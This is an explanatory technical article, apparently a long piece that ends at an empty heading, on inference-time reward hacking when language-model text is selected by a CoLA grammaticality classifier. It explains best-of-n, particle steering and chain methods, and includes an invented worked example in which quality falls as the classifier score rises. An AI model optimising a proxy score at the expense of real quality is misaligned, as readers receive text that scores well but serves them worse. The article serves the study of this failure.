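# Reward hacking when text is sampled against a classifier score: why a grammaticality reward is not text quality

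## What does it mean to sample text against a learned reward?

Sampling against a learned reward steers a text generator without retraining it. A language model produces many candidate texts, a second model scores each one, and a selection rule favours the candidates with high scores. The reward is "learned" because the second model is a neural network trained to predict labels that people gave to example sentences, such as grammatical or ungrammatical, polite or toxic. Engineers use the method to make text more fluent or less offensive, and to get more correct answers from a model they cannot or do not want to train further. Its characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which the selected texts score well but lack the quality the score was meant to measure.

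Most language models produce text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A diffusion language model works on a whole passage at once. MDLM, a small diffusion model with 170 million parameters, starts from a row of blanks. At every step, its network predicts how probable each token in the vocabulary is for each blank, and a few blanks turn into tokens, which stay fixed in the standard version. The passage is full after about a thousand steps. Suppose MDLM continues the prompt "Once upon a time" twenty times, and some of the continuations are passable but many are garbled. A classifier then scores each one by the probability that it is acceptable English, and only the highest-scoring continuation is kept.

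*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate version of this method, with a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) as one of its scores. Diffusion models of text generally trail left-to-right models on measures of fluency, and applying a fluency score during generation is a simple way to compensate. The output can still be odd. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a continuation of "Once upon a time" that was selected by a classifier score. That classifier rewarded positive sentiment, not grammar, and the selected text began "this was one of my favorite taglines in Indie Match Match" before breaking into fragments. A single example proves little, but a sentiment classifier presumably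 scores words like "favorite" highly, and nothing in the score required the rest to make sense.

The *base model* is the language model that produces candidate texts before any reward is applied, and p(x) is the probability it gives to a text x. A *reward* r(x) is a number assigned to x that the sampler tries to make high. It is a *proxy reward* when it comes from a learned model that stands in for something harder to measure. Here that is *true quality*, meaning how good careful human readers would judge the text to be overall, which experiments can only approximate. In the main case, the proxy reward is the *acceptability score*, the probability of "acceptable" from a CoLA classifier.

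*Perplexity* measures how poorly a given language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far a steered distribution q has moved from the base model p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts x drawn from q, in nats if the logarithm is natural. If a sampler returns only texts from the better-scoring half of the base model's output and keeps their relative odds the same, its KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

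### The tilted distribution

Picking a winner from twenty drafts is a procedure, and one would like to know what it is a procedure for. The usual answer is that it approximates the *tilted distribution*:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Each text keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The *tilt strength* λ sets how much weight the reward has relative to the base model; many papers write β for 1/λ. For example, suppose the base model produces one text a hundred times as often as another, and the common text has a reward of 0.2 and the rare one 0.9. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the rare text against the common one by exp(0.7), about 2, so it remains rare. At λ = 10, the value that Singhal and colleagues used for text, the factor is exp(7), about 1,100, and the rare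 text becomes about eleven times as likely as the common one.

Why this formula and not another? Because it is the exact solution to a natural problem, that of finding the distribution q which maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p),

the expected reward minus a charge for leaving the base model. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Take logarithms in the definition of p* and solve for the reward: r(x) = (1/λ)[log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. Put this into J(q) and write the KL term out as an average of log q(x) − log p(x). The log p(x) terms cancel, which leaves

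J(q) = (1/λ)[log Z − KL(q‖p*)].

Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so J is largest exactly when q = p*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a penalty for leaving the base model, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on the few texts that tie for it. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the problem of a bad reward, because even if r captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a generator that could produce only one text. With the penalty in place, they argue, the formula amounts to Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior and exp(λ r(x)) is the evidence. This view splits the job into choosing a target distribution and then approximating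 it. Either step can fail separately, since the target may not match what people want and the sampler may approximate it poorly.

Nobody can sample from p* exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 texts of fifty tokens. Sampling one token at a time does not help, because the correct probability of the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

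One way around the obstacle is to fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights in many small gradient steps until its own distribution is close to p*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chat models, does this with J as its objective. Samplers leave the weights unchanged. They need extra computation for every text, but the user can swap the classifier or change λ between texts, and can recover the original model by removing the classifier.

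Sampling and fine-tuning also carry different risks of reward hacking. A sampler selects from text that the base model already produces with some frequency, whereas fine-tuning can gradually lead a model to produce kinds of text that the base model would practically never have produced. On the other hand, Faria and Smith (2025) note in *Sample, Don't Search* that large fine-tuning efforts generally alternate between training the model and retraining the reward on human preferences about the model's latest output. This keeps the model from exploiting regions where the reward has no training data. An off-the-shelf classifier attached to a sampler is not retrained this way. Findings about one setting therefore need further argument before they can be applied to the other.

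### Best-of-n

The simplest sampler, used in the opening example, draws n complete texts independently from the base model, computes the reward of each, and returns the text with the highest reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes this method as widely used. It is appealing because it needs only samples from the base model and scores from the classifier.

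Increasing n makes the optimisation stronger. The procedure has no λ, but Faria and Smith work out which λ a given n corresponds to. Under strong assumptions, chiefly that the rewards of the base model's texts follow a bell curve (or a mixture of them) with standard deviation σ, the output of best-of-n looks roughly like a tilted distribution whose λ grows with the square root of log n. For a single bell curve, their formula gives a λ of about 2.2/σ for 64 drafts and about 3.5/σ for 4,096. λ therefore grows slowly but without limit, and a larger n always means a more extreme winner. The equivalence is loose, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions that for finite n the method does not necessarily approximate the tilted distribution at all.

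Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues study, reintroduces λ. It draws n texts, as best-of-n does, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)). At λ = 0 the classifier has no influence and each of the n texts is equally likely to be picked; as λ grows, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n. The sample size n limits how extreme the available texts are, and λ sets how strongly the procedure favors high-scoring texts among them.

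Both versions are wasteful. If one draft in a thousand has the desired property, nearly all the computation goes into finished texts that are discarded.

### Particle steering

Particle steering, or sequential Monte Carlo, selects among texts while they are still being generated. It generates k texts, called particles, in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman-Kac steering, after the branch of probability theory that supplies its guarantees. For a masked diffusion model, it works as follows, with t counting down from T (all blanks) to 0 (finished text).

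1. Propose. Each of the k particles goes through some ordinary denoising steps of the base model, so that a few more blanks turn into tokens.
2. Weight. The classifier needs a whole text, so the program fills the remaining blanks provisionally from the model's current predictions and scores the result. Call this provisional reward r̂(x_t). The particle's weight is the *difference potential*, G_t = exp(λ[r̂(x_t) − r̂(x_{t+1})]), which is large if the provisional score has gone up since the previous check.
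3. Resample. Draw k particles from the current k, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Some now exist in several copies and others are gone. Return to the first step until no blanks remain.

Suppose k = 4 and λ = 10, and since the last check one particle's provisional reward has risen by 0.1, two particles' rewards have not changed, and one's has fallen by 0.2. The weights are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.14. On average, this produces 2.2 copies of the particle whose reward rose, 0.8 of each particle whose reward did not change, and 0.1 of the particle whose reward fell, so that particle nearly always disappears.

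Multiplying the weights along a particle's history shows why they use differences in reward. In the product's exponent, each provisional reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the last and the first. Every particle began as the same row of blanks, so the first reward is a shared constant, and the product is proportional to exp(λ r(x_0)), which is the tilt. Other potentials with the same product would work as well in theory, but in practice the choice matters. The difference potential has a known weakness with bounded scores, such as a classifier's probability. A particle that reaches the maximum early cannot raise its score any further, so it competes badly against particles whose scores are still rising.

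The same scheme works for left-to-right models. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with book reviews steered towards praise. Half a sentence gives a classifier little information, so Zhao and colleagues train an extra function to estimate, from a given beginning, how well the finished text is likely to score. A diffusion model has a rough version of the whole passage at every stage, so an off-the-shelf classifier is enough.

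Two settings increase the pressure toward high reward: λ and the number of particles k. A larger λ sharpens every round of resampling. A larger k adds pressure because, for text, Singhal and colleagues return only the highest-scoring particle at the end. This last step is best-of-n among the finished particles, so the pressure it adds has no ceiling as k grows. Without that step, a larger k should only improve the approximation, since the population of finished particles converges to p* for the chosen λ as k grows.

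### Revising a finished text

Particle steering makes one pass, so a particle that drops out early never returns, even if it would have ended well. Markov chain methods start from a finished text and revise it repeatedly, with an acceptance rule designed so that, in the long run, the texts the chain visits follow the distribution p*.

QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, is a simple example. It cuts the current text at a random point and has the base model write a new ending. If the new version has a higher reward, QAlign keeps it. If the reward is lower, QAlign keeps the new version with probability exp(λ × the change in reward) and otherwise returns to the old one. A small correction applies when the two versions differ in length. At λ = 10, a revision that lowers the reward by 0.1 is kept 37% of the time. The constant Z cancels out because the rule only compares two texts.

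Dang and colleagues do something similar for diffusion models with *particle Gibbs*, which wraps a chain around particle steering:

- Run the base model once and store the whole run, every intermediate state from blanks to finished text. This is the reference trajectory.
- Start k new particles, but tie one of them to the reference, so that it repeats the stored run step by step.
- Propose, weight and resample as before. The other k − 1 particles may copy the reference's current state and branch off from it, while the reference itself survives every round whatever its weight.
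- At the end, pick one of the k finished texts with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)). Its run becomes the new reference. Repeat for m iterations.

With m = 1, this is one pass of particle steering in which the reference takes up one slot. The gain is supposed to come from later iterations, which explore variations on a text that has already scored well.

Given at least two particles and accurate provisional rewards, increasing the number of iterations, m, brings the output closer to p* and then keeps it there. The chain starts from an unsteered text, so the first iterations raise the reward and the KL divergence, but only up to the level set by λ. Faria and Smith's main argument for chains is that a larger budget improves the approximation to a fixed target, whereas in best-of-n a larger budget moves the target. This holds only if the program accepts whatever text the chain produces.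 Dang and colleagues also offer an adaptive version that keeps iterating until the output's reward passes a threshold, which adds its own pressure toward higher reward.

### When the reward rises and the text gets worse

Optimising the proxy reward too strongly can lower the true reward with any of these samplers. Khalaf and colleagues call this *inference-time reward hacking*. Let θ be the setting that controls a sampler, such as n in best-of-n or λ in soft best-of-n, and suppose that raising θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a value θ† beyond which the expected true reward is lower than it was at θ†, even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They call θ† the hacking threshold, and it is where one would want to stop raising θ. Going past it is usually called *overoptimisation*.

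*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a curve of this shape. Best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises with n and then falls.

The definition concerns averages over many texts. A single garbled passage with a high score is a hack in the everyday sense, but it can occur well below the threshold, while the average is still improving. The assumption about θ also excludes some settings. Once a particle Gibbs chain has converged, further iterations change neither the proxy reward nor the KL divergence, so λ must serve as θ instead of m.

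The condition about true reward is harder to meet because somebody has to measure that reward. A continuation of "Once upon a time" has no answer key, unlike a mathematics problem. Even Khalaf and colleagues used another reward model's scores as the true reward when they trained their own proxy rewards.

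## What does a grammaticality classifier measure, and what does it miss?

The acceptability score is based on example sentences that linguists wrote to argue about syntax. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected these sentences into the CoLA corpus to test how much grammar neural networks learn. The corpus is only partly suited to choosing between drafts of a story or a restaurant review.

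### The sentences and their labels

CoLA holds 10,657 English sentences from 23 publications, among them several syntax textbooks, a reference work on the behaviour of thousands of verbs, and a 1967 dissertation on how English forms questions. Linguists often make a point with two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". Native speakers accept the first and reject the second. Wherever possible the label is the original author's own yes-or-no verdict, and about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. Some examples:

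| Sentence | Label | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The jeweller inscribed the ring with the name. | acceptable | |
| I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl. | acceptable | |
| Maryann should leaving. | unacceptable | wrong verb form |
| What did Bill buy potatoes and? | unacceptable | asks about one half of a pair joined by "and" |
| Kim persuaded it to rain. | unacceptable | "persuade" needs somebody to persuade |
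| Usually, any lion is majestic. | unacceptable | "usually" clashes with "any" |

Each bad sentence in the training data has one identifiable fault and otherwise resembles a good one. Warstadt and his co-authors left out four kinds of example that linguists mark as bad. Some are odd only to someone who knows certain facts, such as how long a fall takes in "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". Some are fine in themselves but cannot carry the meaning the linguist had in mind. Some break a schoolroom rule that native speakers don't follow by instinct, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with", and some contain an invented word, such as "This train is arrivable". Leaving these out makes sense in a study of grammar, but it means the classifier never trains on a sentence whose only fault is that it makes no sense given how the world works.

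People agree with the labels fairly well. Five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers, judged 200 of the sentences and on average agreed with the label 86.1% of the time. Their majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two of those 13 percentage points to scanning errors that garbled a sentence or lost its acceptability mark, and the rest to missing context and dialect differences. The students agreed with their majority vote 93% of the time, so much of the disagreement is between the students and the published labels rather than among the students.

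### From labels to a reward

The classifier in the steering experiments is a version of RoBERTa, a network that its makers first trained to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text. To turn it into a judge of acceptability, an engineer adds a final layer that outputs two numbers for each input, a for "acceptable" and u for "unacceptable", and converts them into a probability:

P(acceptable | x) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(u))

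Training then adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log P(correct label) over the 8,551 training sentences. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives a typical recipe of six passes through the data in batches of 32, or about 1,600 small updates. This is so little training that most of the classifier's grammatical ability must come from the earlier word-filling stage. Warstadt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own older networks, which gained much of their skill from as few as 300 labelled sentences.

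This probability is the acceptability score used as the reward. Singhal et al. and Dang et al. both used a ready-made classifier of this kind from TextAttack, a library for building inputs that fool text classifiers.

The classifier is trained on yes-or-no labels, so its output measures confidence, not the degree of grammaticality. Linguists disagree about whether acceptability itself comes in degrees. Warstadt and colleagues thought yes-or-no labels were good enough for their purpose because linguists generally design their examples to be clear cases. They dropped sentences that an author had marked with a single question mark and labeled those marked as more doubtful unacceptable. Generated text contains many unclear cases. If one draft scores 0.95 and another 0.75, both are classified as more likely acceptable than not, and the second may score lower only because it contains a construction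 that is rare in syntax textbooks. The tilt still counts the gap as a difference in value, and at λ = 10 it multiplies the odds of the first draft against the second by exp(2), or about 7.4.

### How accurate are these classifiers?

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that answered "acceptable" every time would be right about 70% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated answers, however lopsided the labels are. If TP and TN are the numbers of sentences correctly accepted and correctly rejected, and FP and FN the numbers wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, then

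MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable, and it accepts 65 of the good ones and 15 of the 30 bad ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its MCC is only 0.49, and it accepts half of the bad sentences. Accepting bad sentences is the more harmful kind of error in a reward, because sampling favors texts that the classifier accepts.

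CoLA has two test sets. The in-domain set has 530 sentences from the same 17 publications as the training data, and the out-of-domain set has 533 from six other publications. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* explains that a classifier can do well on the out-of-domain set only if it has learned to recognise bad English in general, beyond the particular rules that the training sources discuss. Warstadt and colleagues' best network had an accuracy of 77.2% in-domain and 73.2% out-of-domain, with MCCs of 0.341 and 0.281. Human judges had an average accuracy of 85.0% in-domain and 87.2% out-of-domain.

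Later classifiers, built on large pre-trained networks, are much better. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, trained BERT-large, a close relative of RoBERTa, twenty times from different random starts. The average MCC was 0.582 and the best was 0.622, compared with 0.697 for individual human judges. Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues (2022), in *RoMe*, report an out-of-domain accuracy of 80.6% for the classifier inside their evaluation metric. This figure needs caution because they describe the classifier as both BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base, and they cite the CoLA paper for it, where no network scores above 73.2% on that set. If the figure is correct, it is a little over halfway between the accuracy of always answering "acceptable" (about 69%) and that of the average human judge.

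Comparisons across papers are generally unreliable. *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (2021) criticizes most studies for reporting accuracy instead of MCC, but lists 69.1 and 69.2 as the accuracies of two strong networks from 2020. These figures are almost certainly MCCs multiplied by 100, since the usual leaderboard for CoLA reports MCC. If so, the best classifiers had matched individual linguistics students by 2020.

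The remaining errors follow a pattern. Warstadt and Bowman labelled 1,043 CoLA sentences by the constructions they contain and measured performance on each construction. BERT did well on unusual arrangements of a verb and its objects, as in "Sue gave Dan a book" or "The book was read". It did worse where two words depend on each other across a distance, as in "What do you think I ate?", where "what" is the object of "ate". Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023), in *JCoLA*, found much the same with a Japanese corpus of 10,020 sentences. The breakdown is rough because the sentences for each construction came from the linguistics literature and weren't designed as a controlled test. Still, long sentences with distant dependencies are common in ordinary prose and comparatively rare among textbook examples.

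### From example sentences to fifty-token passages

Even the out-of-domain test sentences come from linguistics. They are short, complete and hand-made, like those in the training set. Warstadt and colleagues completed fragments, so that "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", and replaced words that were not among the 100,000 most frequent.

The steering experiments instead score passages that can stop mid-sentence. Singhal and colleagues generated continuations of 50 tokens, which is two or three ordinary sentences, and the limit can fall anywhere in a sentence. Among the samples that Dang and colleagues print (selected for positive sentiment, not grammar), one stops at "embrace it as a" and another in the middle of the word "antioxidant". A careful reader would blame the length limit and judge the rest of the text. A classifier can't learn to do this from CoLA, where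 a missing word is one of the faults that make a sentence unacceptable. A draft that happens to finish a sentence on its fiftieth token may therefore well outscore a better draft that is cut off.

During particle steering, the classifier mostly scores unfinished text. Singhal and colleagues resampled 50 times in each run, and the classifier scored provisional versions of the text in every round but the last. The diffusion model predicts each blank separately, so two neighbouring blanks that could hold "New York" or "San Francisco" may come out as "New Francisco". Early in a run, when nearly everything is blank, the provisional text can be full of such mismatches, and CoLA contains nothing like it.

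The faults also differ in kind. A linguist's bad example contains one subtle violation, whereas a weak generator produces broken phrases, abrupt changes of subject and loops. Warstadt and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real English sentences from fakes, made by sampling from a small language model or by shuffling some words of a real sentence. Tested on CoLA without training on its labels, none of the classifiers had an MCC above 0.302 in-domain or 0.180 out-of-domain. Skill at recognising garbled text carried over only weakly to judging linguists' examples, at least in networks of that generation. Steering relies on transfer in the opposite direction, from linguists' examples to garbled text, which the experiment did not test.

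There is some evidence that the transfer works coarsely. Singhal and colleagues scored unsteered text from three models. Acceptability was 87.6 out of 100 for GPT-2 Medium, an older left-to-right model, 68.3 for the diffusion model SSD-LM, and 28.9 for MDLM. Perplexity gives the same ranking. So the classifier can separate a mostly fluent model from a mostly garbled one. But agreement on model averages does not establish that it can do the finer task of picking the best of several passages from the same model.

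### Nonsense, scrambled words and repetition

Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from his book *Syntactic Structures* (1957), is the best-known example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. English speakers recognise it as well formed, while the same words in reverse order do not form a sentence.

It is unclear whether a CoLA classifier would give Chomsky's sentence a high acceptability score. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish grammaticality, which depends on a formal theory of grammar, from acceptability, which depends on native speakers' intuitions. They also count some violations of meaning as unacceptable, where a verb requires a living or thinking participant and does not get one, as in "Kim persuaded it to rain" in the table above. Ideas that sleep could be a violation of the same kind, so the classifier might reject Chomsky's sentence.

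This would not protect a sampler from nonsense in general. In "The lake is three inches deep, and whales cross it every morning by train," every verb has a suitable subject, and the sentence is absurd only because of facts about lakes, whales and trains. Warstadt and colleagues deliberately excluded such oddities from the corpus.

A classifier with the best overall score on CoLA can be unreliable even on more obvious errors, such as scrambled word order. Warstadt and colleagues tested several networks on simple sentences such as "Bo read the book" and four rearrangements of each, such as "Bo the book read" and "read Bo the book". One network separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an MCC of 0.988, but the best network overall scored only 0.650, and another scored 0.381. On a test with reflexive pronouns ("I amused themselves"), all of them came close to chance. RoBERTa is a much stronger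 network, so these figures should not be read as estimates for it.

Rony and colleagues give only one example of repetition. Their BERT classifier gave 0.17 to "Elon elon elon elon founded tesla tesla tesla", and 0.94 and 0.96 to two ordinary sentence pairs. The low score is correct, but the repetition here also makes the sentence ungrammatical. A harder case is a passage like "The soup was good. The soup was good. The soup was good.", in which every sentence is grammatical. If a program scores a text sentence by sentence and averages the results, repeating a good sentence can never lower the average below that sentence's own score. If the classifier scores the whole passage at once, as in the steering experiments, the result depends on how the network handles a kind of input that its training data lacked.

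### What acceptability leaves out

Suppose the prompt is "The lake", and a sampler has to choose between two invented continuations:

- "The lake is a lake. It is near some places. There is water in the lake. My cousin sold his car to a dentist. The lake is a lake."
- "The lake road close today because ice. Take bridge, is open until six."

A linguist could use any sentence of the first text as an example of acceptable English, but the text repeats itself, contains no information about the lake, and digresses to a cousin's car. The second text has several errors of the type that CoLA marks as unacceptable, but anyone driving to the lake would much prefer it. Suppose a classifier gives the first text 0.95 and the second 0.30. At λ = 10, the tilt then favours the first by a factor of about 665.

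CoLA defines acceptability for single sentences, so it does not cover *coherence* between sentences or *repetition* from one sentence to the next. *Relevance* to the prompt counts only to the extent that the words must fit together grammatically. *Truth* does not count, since "The bridge is open until six" is just as acceptable on a day when the bridge is shut. *Informativeness* does not count either, and a short, bland sentence may even score higher than a specific one because it has fewer opportunities for error. *Style* is mostly absent too. The corpus accepts the sentence about the father and the hoot-owl, which suits a comic monologue but would look strange in a news report.

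A grammaticality score is still useful when a small diffusion model produces mostly garble. Ungrammaticality is the worst fault of such text, and it is sensible to fix it first because readers cannot judge whether a passage is true or relevant if they cannot parse it. The score becomes less useful as the text becomes readable and its remaining faults are not grammatical.

### How evaluation research uses the same classifier

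Researchers also use CoLA classifiers in automatic measures of text quality, but only as one component. In *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, Zhu and Bhat (2020) compute separate scores for grammaticality, non-redundancy, focus, and structure and coherence. They take these criteria from the guidelines that the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations of automatic summaries, gave to its human judges.

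- Grammaticality: for every sentence, GRUEN combines the output of a CoLA-trained BERT with an estimate of how probable the sentence is, then averages over sentences.
- Non-redundancy: it compares every pair of sentences on four measures of overlap, such as the number of shared words, and subtracts 0.1 each time a measure passes its threshold.
- Focus: it subtracts 0.1 for each pair of neighbouring sentences whose meanings are too dissimilar.
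- Structure and coherence: a network trained to tell whether two stretches of text stand in their original order checks whether the order of the sentences is natural.

The acceptability score is thus half of one component out of four. It is applied to single complete sentences, because Zhu and Bhat split the text first. On 2,086 machine-written news summaries, the rank correlation between GRUEN's total and human ratings of overall linguistic quality was 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the best other measure they tested. That is a moderate correlation for a measure with four components. Zhu and Bhat designed GRUEN to measure only the quality of the language, so a fluent, well-organised summary that gets the facts wrong can score highly. They left a fifth item in the guidelines, whether it is clear what the pronouns refer to, for later work.

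RoMe, the metric of Rony and colleagues, is for tasks that have a correct answer. It measures how similar a generated sentence is in meaning to a reference sentence supplied by a person, and how much the two differ in grammatical structure. A small neural network then combines these two features with the probability from a CoLA classifier into one score. On 100 dialogue utterances, adding the classifier's probability raised the correlation with human judgment from 69.1 to 70.1 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), a gain that could easily be chance. Grammar was also added last, after features that already penalise many garbled sentences, so the gain measures only what grammar added to them. Still, Rony and colleagues did not find that grammar carries most of the information about quality. Most of the correlation comes from the comparison with a reference, which doesn't exist for an open-ended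 continuation of "The lake".

### Several faults, one number

A sampler that keeps one draft out of twenty has to rank them, and it can do so with a single number. The information this number leaves out depends on how it is calculated.

When the acceptability score is the only reward, no other quality affects the tilt. If two texts both score 0.9, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model however large λ is, even if one is true and the other false, or one is a story and the other a list of brand names. If their scores differ, the tilt favours the higher-scoring text at the same rate regardless of how else the texts differ.

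Adding up several components, as GRUEN does, covers more qualities but lets a gain in one offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. Suppose one draft has a grammaticality score of 0.9 and loses 0.2 for repetition, while another scores 0.8 for grammar and loses 0.1 for an abrupt change of subject. If their coherence scores are equal, so are their totals, although a human editor would revise them differently. If steering then raises the second draft's total by 0.1, the abrupt change of subject may have gone, or the grammar score may have risen by 0.2 while a new repetition took away 0.1. Someone who records only the total can't tell which happened.

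Zhu and Bhat chose GRUEN's penalties so that the total score would match human judgments on a validation set of machine-written text. That text had not been selected for high GRUEN scores, and the penalties reflect how much people minded each fault there. Steering text toward a high score can change the mix of faults, and a penalty of 0.1 for a repetition may then be far too small.

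## Why does a higher score stop meaning better text?

One can always split a classifier's score into the part that people want and a remainder:

r(x) = v(x) + e(x)

Here v(x) is the true quality of the text x, on the same scale as the score, and e(x) is the classifier's error. If a careful reader gives the repetitive lake text a quality of 0.2 and the classifier gives it 0.95, the error is 0.75. The equation is true by definition of e. The sampler has access only to the sum, which can be high because of quality, error, or both. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for error as well as quality. How much of each the sampler gets depends on how the two vary across the base model's texts.

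### Noise

In the mildest case, the classifier's error is independent of quality. Suppose the score is quality plus error, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the base model's texts. By symmetry, any above-average score is, in expectation, half quality and half error. The highest-scoring of twenty drafts then has an expected score of 2.64, of which 1.32 is quality and 1.32 is error. With a hundred drafts, the expected score is 3.55 and each half is 1.77. If the error instead has standard deviation σ, quality accounts for an expected fraction 1/(1+σ²) of the score.

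Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The winning draft's score is too high for its quality, and the error grows with n, but quality grows with n too. This kind of noise wastes computation and inflates the reported gains, but it does not make the text worse.

### A correlation that gives out

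Quality falls only if the highest-scoring texts are worse on average than texts that score slightly lower. *From Curiosity to Caution* explains that a learned reward may be roughly right about the base model's typical output, but as n grows, the selected texts become less typical, and some score highly because of accidental patterns the reward model picked up in training. With an acceptability score, quality can fall for an even simpler reason. The score tracks quality while garbled text is the main fault, but among grammatical texts, the blandest may score highest.

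Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise for best-of-n. Rank the base model's texts by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality of the texts at rank u. All n drafts rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the mean quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 1 the density is flat, so the score has no effect on which text is selected. At n = 8, half of the selected texts come from the top-scoring 8% of the base model's texts, and at n = 64 half come from the top 1.1%. A fault found only in the very highest-scoring texts therefore rarely shows up until n is large. If only the top 0.1% of texts are bad, the highest-scoring of twenty drafts is one of them about 2% of the time.

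The tilted distribution obeys an equally simple rule. Raising λ a little makes each text more probable in proportion to how far its score lies above the current average. From this it follows that

d/dλ E_λ[v] = Cov_λ(r, v),

where the subscript means that the averages run over the texts the sampler returns at that λ. If one replaces v by r, the right-hand side becomes the variance of the score, which is never negative. The mean score therefore always rises with λ. Mean quality rises for as long as score and quality are positively correlated *among the texts that the sampler currently returns*, and it falls once that correlation turns negative. The correlation in the base model's ordinary output determines only the first step.

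### A worked example

Suppose the base model writes four kinds of text, with these invented figures:

| Kind of text | Base probability | Acceptability score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| bland | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| ungrammatical but useful | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| classifier-fooling | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.1 |

Among the three kinds of text that score 0.90 or more, the correlation between score and quality is −0.91, so the higher-scoring kinds tend to be worse. Including the fourth kind raises the correlation to 0.38, which makes the score look like a reasonable guide to quality.

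At λ = 3 the products of base probability and exp(λ × score) are 4.46 for good, 1.95 for bland, 1.35 for ungrammatical and 0.92 for classifier-fooling. They add up to 8.68, so good texts now have probability 4.46/8.68 = 0.51. The same calculation at other settings gives:

| λ | good | bland | ungrammatical | fooling | mean score | mean quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0 |
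| 3 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 1.83 |

Up to λ = 3, raising λ improves the text, mostly by replacing ungrammatical texts with good ones. Mean quality peaks near λ = 3.5. By λ = 10 almost no ungrammatical texts remain, so raising λ further mostly changes the proportions of three fluent kinds of text, which the classifier ranks in the wrong order. From λ = 3 to λ = 50 the mean score rises by 0.15 while mean quality falls by 0.27, so the mean error grows by 0.42.

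At λ = 10, text from the tilted distribution is no better than text from the unsteered model, although its classifier score is 0.94 instead of 0.58. With best-of-n on the same texts, quality declines sooner, from a mean of 0.61 at n = 2 to 0.58 at n = 4 and 0.39 at n = 20.

Every text of a kind has the same score in this example, so the scores contain no noise. Mean quality declines only because of how the score ranks the fluent kinds. If good texts scored 0.995 and nothing else changed, mean quality would approach 0.9 as λ grew. Whether steering hard leads to overoptimisation therefore depends on which texts score highest.

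### What changes when the score is a probability

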